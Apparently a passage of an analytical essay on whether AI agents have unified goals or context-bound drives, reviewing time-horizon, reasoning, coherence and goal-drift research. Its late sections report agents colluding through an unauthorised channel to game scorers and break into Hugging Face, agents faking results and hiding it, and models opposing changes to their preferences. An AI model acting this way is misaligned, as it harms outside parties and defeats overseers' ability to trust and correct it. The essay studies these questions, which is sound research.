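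Uneven skills could produce the same gap. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard on both. Its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes and its 50% horizon about 118 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18. The half it is bad at accounts for most of its failures on short tasks and almost none of its successes on long ones.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. Based on a more flexible curve, he concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, though Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes the hazard appear to fall, as he had noted in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that on METR's type of curve, any ratio of a quarter or less could come from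 tasks that each have a constant hazard.

Zhao uses repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed on both short attempts as often as on the long one. If the hazard falls during a task, the agent should succeed on both short attempts less often, because it goes through the risky opening twice. In METR's data, agents mostly succeed on both short attempts more often than on the long one.

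So none of Zhao's main analyses shows a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the hazard seems to rise, but this result relies on assumptions that Zhao can't confirm from the data, such as that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The rise also disappears in METR's newer data if Zhao includes only tasks with measured human times. A rising hazard might mean that mistakes accumulate, or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need.

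In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that agents' repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. This looks more like a coverage limit than a composition limit. If occasional random slips were the main problem, agents would fail on different tasks each time, but these agents mostly fail on the same ones. The heuristics picture and the stall view both predict gaps of this kind. A general planner could also find some tasks consistently harder than others, so the result doesn't rule one out.

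### METR's series and where it stops

METR's best-known results are these:

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

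The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. Based on these values, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months in the original paper. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

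The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying a horizon by the same factor also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

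By early 2026, composition had not imposed a ceiling on software tasks. This counts against the stall view, but its defenders can point out that the result depends heavily on the kind of work. METR reported in a January note that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Differences this large fit a collection of skills better than one ability that applies everywhere, although a general planner might also have trouble making coffee if it couldn't see properly.

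Accelerating growth in the length of tasks a system can complete would not by itself distinguish planners from collections of heuristics, since either could produce it. As a system approached the ability to notice and repair any mistake, its maximum task length should grow faster and faster, because with that ability it would have no maximum. Accumulated skills could produce the same acceleration. A ten-day project may require few skills that a one-day project doesn't, so a system that learns skills at a steady rate would double its maximum task length more and more quickly.

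We can see better what heuristics contribute by preventing a model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's model has a time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes under this condition. The same group, using data up to April 2026, had forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Models are therefore getting better at working without written reasoning much faster than expected, as the heuristics picture would predict. They still do far less this way than the best models do when they can reason in text, although the two abilities were measured on different sets of tasks. A network may also plan internally, as Leela's does, so not everything it does without writing is a heuristic.

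### Games without instructions

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, and to do so in novel situations. Long software tasks mainly test careful step-by-step thinking. People's ability to reason in novel situations is limited too, since very few could play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their heads.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test behaviour in novel situations. Each task is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this compared with people, who can solve every game.

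When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its record of what has happened. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Poor record-keeping therefore accounted for much of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness.

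Chollet had said that memorising more skills wouldn't enable a system to master new things from little data. ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability almost directly, so proponents of the stall view have to explain the rise in scores. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, which are easy to generate and score automatically. But a model that had learned from practice how to explore any unfamiliar game would have learned much of what those proponents said was missing.

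On the unified-planner picture, a system that can plan should do well in new environments, and a rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months is at least consistent with Ruthenis's threshold. But the test penalises wasted moves, so a model could improve for a long time while its score barely changes, and then seem to improve suddenly. The heuristics picture allows for a learned skill of exploring games but didn't predict that models would acquire it so fast. To tell whether this is a game-playing skill or a general ability, researchers would have to test the same models in unfamiliar settings that developers can't easily imitate in training.

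### Research mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and its corrected version of Tier 4 has 43 problems. According to a QbitAI report in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

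But people had already solved those problems. The questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open are a stricter test of novelty, provided they are still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, pointed out that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. This was useful, but closer to a literature search than to a discovery.

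A few months later, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presented a stronger result, a proof produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes proofs a computer can check. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI without human help, although a person ran the two systems.

The stall view is wrong if it denies that language models can ever produce new mathematics. A weaker version, that they can't originate important concepts, could still be true, because proving a stated result is different from deciding which results to look for. Either heuristics or a planner could explain the successes, since a proof can be a new combination of known techniques or the result of a long search that discards failed attempts. Models' limited ability to correct themselves hardly matters when a proof checker is available.

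### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers by other researchers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

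Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who had already answered a question might have been hard to please. But METR found the same weakness in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on an updated set of tests for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but some other abilities continued to improve exponentially.

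The heuristics picture predicted this contrast between work that a computer can score and work that it can't, and the contrast is also the best remaining evidence for the stall view. Supporters of the unified-planner picture must explain why systems that can solve research-level problems still choose badly between ideas. They can reasonably answer that training hasn't yet taught these models to recognise good research, but then the planner depends on learned judgement in the area where it was supposed to have its greatest advantage.

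Poor judgement hasn't stopped AI from speeding up research. In a separate study, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that it didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. People can supply the judgement in this arrangement, so a system that seriously lacks it can still be extremely productive.

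Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do alone. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which excludes much of the messy work people do in practice. He reports that at 80% success, the task horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. Five months is too short to show a limit, but if the slower growth continues, diminishing returns may already be affecting real work while benchmark scores keep rising.

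### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

If reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, pretraining may limit what the model can achieve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. But when the researchers allowed many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the original models solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good lines of reasoning more likely but didn't create new ones.

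For example, suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts before training and 60% after. The trained model looks far more capable on a single attempt, but the original has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training also reduces the model's chance on another problem from 1% to zero, the trained model will solve fewer problems when each model gets hundreds of attempts per problem.

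*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers invented functions that transform strings of letters, so that a model couldn't have seen them in pretraining, and first taught it each function separately. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to apply one function to the result of another, including in pairs it hadn't practised and in longer chains than any in its training. This ability carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to imitate correct answers from the same data had none of these effects.

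The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning adds skills when practice requires new combinations, and mostly improves existing ones when the model can already solve the problems occasionally. Yue and colleagues' result is what we would expect if the stall view were right. Yuan and colleagues' result supports the heuristics picture, particularly Arora and Goyal's argument that competence can grow by combining skills. Neither experiment shows that training creates a general planner.

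Even if training only makes existing skills more reliable, it can greatly improve performance on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each half the time, it completes the task on about one attempt in a thousand. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the task on about 60% of attempts. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the trained model may have learned nothing new, since the original model would eventually have succeeded by luck. But nobody can run a month-long project a thousand times and pick out the attempt that worked, especially if success is hard to check.

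Training can also teach habits that hurt performance. In the AlgBench tests, Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes chose the right algorithm and then abandoned it partway through, at words such as "wait" or "but". Changing course helps when the first approach is wrong, but a model that judges its approaches poorly may do worse with more time to think, because it has more chances to abandon a plan that was working.

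## Whether a system's drives merge as it grows more capable

A model that abandons a working plan halfway through a proof is inconsistent over a few minutes. The claim that no unified goal forms is about a different kind of inconsistency, between one situation and another. If the unified-planner view is right, inconsistency between situations should fade as systems become more capable.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made an early attempt to check this with a survey in 2023. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. In every category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

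He presents the survey as a pilot, and its results depend heavily on what people took "coherence" to mean. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He worded the question in three ways, asking how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The first two wordings favour simple things, as a commenter noted under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of a later study. Google is harder than a thermostat to describe as having one goal, but it may still pursue its many aims skilfully. Only the third wording is about whether an entity's parts work against each other.

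More intelligent animals also act in more kinds of situation, which gives observers more behaviour to reconcile. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but that people understand fewer of its actions. For organisations, part of the pattern may come from how the list was chosen. If an organisation can become well known by being either clever or single-minded, the clever ones on a list of well-known organisations will tend to be less single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general. The survey is therefore better evidence about how people use the word "coherent" than about what will happen to AI.

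### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave each model the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average:

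error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

For example, suppose two models each write a program that has to pass ten tests, and each fails 20% of the tests on average. Model A fails the same two tests every time, while Model B has a 20% chance of failing each test on any given run.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
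| Error incoherence | 0% | 80% |

The two models are equally good by the usual measure. But running Model A again won't help, while running Model B again often will.

On pass-or-fail tests, a model that improves evenly always becomes more incoherent by this measure, because its remaining failures become exceptions to what it usually does. If Model B improves until it passes each test 90% of the time, for example, its error halves to 0.10, but its error incoherence rises from 80% to 90%.

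Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the software problems of SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. (For the multiple-choice questions they mainly used a version of the split designed for probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.)

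Error incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in all of these settings. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. Instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave them more opportunity to catch mistakes. Averaging many answers to a question also reduced it, since an average of 32 answers has about a thirty-second of the variance of one answer. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action that it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

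In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed level or fell as model size increased, and the trend was noisy.

The last experiment is the most relevant to the dispute about planners. Hägele and colleagues used an ordinary optimisation program to generate 20,000 paths towards the lowest point of a valley-shaped mathematical function. They trained transformers of different sizes to predict the next step on these paths, then let each transformer continue from its own predictions. As the transformers got larger, they ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

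### What the measure leaves out

Error incoherence doesn't measure how unified a system's goals are. The household robot that planned for the child's amusement in the afternoon and for tidiness in the evening has conflicting drives. But if we repeated the same afternoon 30 times, it might spread bricks on the floor every time. Judged by tidiness, its error would then be pure bias, and its error incoherence would be zero. A robot with one lifelong goal and an unreliable arm could have an error incoherence near 100%. Testing whether drives change with the context requires changing the context, and these experiments mostly repeated the same task.

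*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a related objection using a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model counts as incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could still pursue a harmful goal. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the same measure. A commenter added that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could appear incoherent.

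The critique also points out that consistent errors can come from inability. The small transformers in the valley experiment had less variable results because they lost the path and got stuck, not because they were pursuing a goal other than reaching the lowest point. They could not easily have learned another goal, since every path in their training data led to the same place. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which goal a network acquires when its training is compatible with several.

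METR's agents are a more realistic example of consistent inability. Repeated attempts at the same task had the same result 83% of the time, which implies an average variance of 0.085. If the agents failed half their attempts, variance would account for only 17% of their error. The other 83% would count as bias, and much of that could come from gaps in their abilities.

There may be another reason why longer attempts at the same question reach more varied answers than shorter ones. Some wrong answers may need a long argument to look plausible, so the variety could come from the question itself. In that case, reasoning for longer wouldn't itself make the model less consistent. The experiment shows a correlation between length and inconsistency, but it doesn't establish the cause.

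The critique argues that error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The critique's author originally made a stronger version of this claim but toned it down after another researcher, David Johnston, objected.

Johnston defended part of the study's reasoning. He argued that a system that became a capable planner before its goals were right would usually take the best route to its wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system hasn't developed in this order, though Johnston considered this evidence extremely weak when extended to much more capable AI. His argument also assumes that the planner has the same wrong goal on every run. If small differences in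 context determined which drive controlled the system, its failures could be inconsistent even if it planned well each time.

Hägele and colleagues responded to the critique by agreeing that calling their measure "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent and add that their method limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals. They stand by their finding about longer tasks, which they call their most robust. They also defended drawing conclusions about future systems, arguing that trends measured in small models have often continued in large ones.

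The paper still predicts that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Part of its argument is that systems that optimise a fixed objective are an infinitesimal fraction of all possible systems of the relevant mathematical kind. The critique responds that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, so this rarity doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce an optimiser. Belrose and Pope found the same mistake in counting arguments for scheming.

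### Preferences that fit one ranking

Other research has found more consistency in larger models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models answered "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders in case a model favoured one position. The full set of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

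Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a single set of values that could explain each model's choices. Their formula allows for some randomness:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ is how much that value fluctuates, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes are one unit apart in value and each has a σ of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The more accurately the fitted values predict a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble a single ranking.

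Utility functions fitted to models' choices predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which a trader could exploit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. The largest models also valued gambles at roughly the average value of their possible results.

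The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking influences behaviour outside the questionnaire, but even the best models often named something else, and naming a painting is very different from acting to save it.

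Forcing a choice also makes indifference hard to identify. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between two outcomes, because reversing the options would make it choose each one half the time. A model with no settled preference still has to pick something, so the method can't distinguish indifference from the preference gaps that Thornley's objection to coherence theorems depends on. The forced choice probably doesn't explain all of large models' consistency, because their choices were more decisive than smaller models' and held up better when the researchers reworded the comparison.

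A simpler explanation may account for much of the result. If a model scores every description by how good it sounds and picks the one with the higher score, its preferences will be circular only through random error. A heuristic learned from human text could produce such scores. Larger models interpret the descriptions more accurately, so their scores should be more stable even if they are no more likely to act on those scores.

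More importantly for the motivation claim, Mazeika and colleagues presented all 500 outcomes in much the same context, a questionnaire. In the notation of contextual utility functions, they measured U(s, c) across many states s while keeping the context c nearly constant. An agent whose preferences changed completely between contexts could still have a perfectly consistent ranking within each one. They showed that larger models rank outcomes more consistently in one context. To find out whether the drives have merged, one would have to ask the same models to make comparable choices while debugging code, negotiating a price or playing a character.

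The values that emerged sometimes differ from the ones a model states. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, although it may deny this when asked directly. Either the model has a hidden ranking that its stated principles don't reflect, or direct questions and forced choices trigger different responses. The second explanation fits context-bound drives at least as well as it fits a unified goal.

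Turner expected strong shards to protect themselves, and another result from Mazeika and colleagues bears on this. They added outcomes in which the model's future preferences would be the reverse of its current ones, and found that larger models were more opposed to large reversals. The researchers note that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

### Keeping a goal over many steps

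Agents give a more direct test because they have to act on a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid. It performed about equally well when they changed the grid's layout without making the task harder. Its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were mostly consistent with that map. The model therefore represented its goal in some form, but the goal came from its instructions, so the result doesn't show what the model would pursue if its instructions left the goal open.

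Over longer runs, agents can lose track of their goals, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the main goal. For example, an agent keeps searching for information it has already found, or an agent that checks results rejects work that meets the requirements. This resembles a context-bound drive, since a tendency useful in one part of a task continues after it stops being useful.

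An agent can lose a goal in different ways, however. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the goal no longer appears in the material the agent is working from, from *binding drift*, in which the goal is still there but the agent has lost track of what the goal refers to. For example, an agent that has to repair one file among many similar ones might forget about the repair (commitment drift) or repair the wrong file (binding drift). Binding drift looks more like a memory problem than a conflict between drives, and fixing it would make an agent more coherent without changing what motivates it.

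Models have become better at resisting goal drift. In one experiment, agents managed investments in a simulated stock market, and every agent drifted to some extent, according to *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025). *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), which follows up on that experiment, reports that recent agents held to the goal of maximising profit much better, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour and failed to correct course.

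This last result fits poorly with the unified-planner picture. A system with a firm goal should treat its predecessor's record as a list of mistakes to fix, but these agents seem to have treated it as a guide to what to do. Language models learned to continue text in the way it began, and that tendency may still compete with their instructions. However, making money for a fictional hedge fund was only an assignment, and an agent could reasonably infer from a long record that the assignment had changed. An agent might be much harder to divert from a goal that training had built into its weights.

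Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing, either. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models' responses over many turns with those of a system that kept to the original goal. The difference levelled off, and occasional reminders of the goal reduced it. Suppose, for example, that each turn adds one unit of drift and 80% of the earlier drift carries over. The total then approaches 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 units. If a reminder cuts the new drift to half a unit, the limit falls to 2.5. If all the earlier drift carried over, the total would grow without limit. So an agent can be fairly steady even though it constantly tends to depart from its instructions, and steadiness alone doesn't show that it is pursuing the right goal.

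### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 coordinated during the attack to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

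METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's earlier account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that their motive was to steal the solutions to the test.

One reading is that this was a drive tied to test settings. Developers had trained the models on huge numbers of automatically scored tasks, and finding out what a scorer accepts would often have raised their reward. The resulting drive could be very strong when a task looks like a scored test and absent otherwise. On this reading, the agents cared about the scorer the way Pope and Turner's baby cares about juice, and they would have had no interest in Hugging Face during a task that didn't look like a test, such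 as booking a holiday.

The agents can also be read as persistently pursuing one end. The attack went on for days, required many steps that were useful only for what they made possible later, and continued despite obstacles. By Soares's behaviourist definition of wanting, the agents wanted to understand the scorer. Mother Jones also describes agents that accepted failure on their own tests to help the group, which a narrow drive to score well on one's own test wouldn't explain. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, saw the incident as confirming long-standing predictions about AI on several levels.

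The agreement of seven hundred agents is weaker evidence for a unified goal than it seems. The agents were running on similar models in similar tests, so the same drive could easily have been active in all of them at once, even if it would disappear in another setting. The sacrifices are harder to explain, although a model could have learned from human writing, or from training in teams, that members of a group put the group first.

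The Decoder also reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents used internally at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and covering up what they had done. So misbehaviour isn't confined to tests like the one in July. But faking a result and attacking another company could come from different drives, and we can't tell from a list of incidents whether one goal led to them all.

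The agents' written accounts of their motives may also be unreliable, as Claude's description of how it adds numbers was. METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. They didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have caught it.

Researchers could test the two readings by giving the same models equally difficult work under three conditions. They would tell the model that a program was scoring it, that a person would use the result, or that nobody would check. If the model focused on the scorer only in the first case, the drive would be bound to tests. If it looked for someone or something to satisfy in all three, and took similar risks to do so, that would be better evidence of a single goal.

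### Danger without a unified goal

Either reading describes a dangerous system. Even if the attackers would have behaved well in a different setting, that did not help the people at Hugging Face. A context-bound drive only has to stay active long enough to do damage, and developers routinely give agents scored tasks.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that a less coherent entity can be more effective. He suggests thinking of effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 40% has an effectiveness of 40. Google was probably more coherent when it had ten employees, but it has far more influence on the world now.

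Inconsistent behaviour can also be dangerous without any harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something disastrous on each run, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand runs, and the good runs don't undo the damage.

A unified goal would still be worse in some ways. Copies of a system that all had the same goal in every context could work towards it in different companies and years without communicating, and each could behave well until the goal was within reach. Context-bound drives make this less likely, because they may change as the system's plan changes its surroundings. The July attack shows that this protection can't be relied on to stop a plan that takes several days, though it may still stop one that takes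 years.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherent AI is less likely to surprise people, because its failures would be obvious at every stage of development. That is plausible for random mistakes, since frequent ones show up in testing. But developers may miss a drive that appears only in situations they haven't tested. For example, a drive might not show up in a million ordinary conversations but appear when developers first connect a thousand agents together.

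### Training for longer tasks

Developers want agents that can finish long projects, so they have reason to remove whatever gets in the way. An agent that switches to another aim halfway through a week-long task fails the task, so reinforcement learning should weaken the tendency to switch. Recent agents resist drift better, which suggests that this is already happening. The Hot Mess paper responds to a similar argument by saying that developers try to reduce a model's total error, whatever mixture of bias and variance it contains.

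Total error can fall while error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises. If squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.03, total error drops by 80%, but error incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. Future models could fail rarely, and mostly in inconsistent ways, yet be much better than today's models at carrying out a plan. If the plan were harmful, a high share of inconsistent errors would be little reassurance.

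Variance may also be hard to eliminate because small deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them, and developers respond to better models by giving them longer tasks. If reliability and task length grow together, the failures people see could remain as erratic as they are now. Sohl-Dickstein suggests watching for a point where intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, which he would regard as a warning sign. But the warning would be useful only if researchers measured whether a system's choices in different contexts serve the same ends, and not just how much its answers vary when they repeat a question.

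Training on long tasks also unifies behaviour only within each task, like the builder who never compared one kitchen's needs with another's. Drives from different tasks would be more likely to merge if one agent had to divide a budget between two jobs during training.

The drive to understand the scorer could be an exception, because it can earn reward in almost any task that a program scores. Training could therefore strengthen it in thousands of contexts until it no longer depended on any one subject. The July attack fits Turner's view that reward more likely than not has some direct influence on agents' decisions, and it should probably raise his low estimate of the chance that reward is the primary basis for those decisions. In ordinary use there is often no scorer, and the drive might then stay inactive or shift to the nearest substitute, such as the user's approval.
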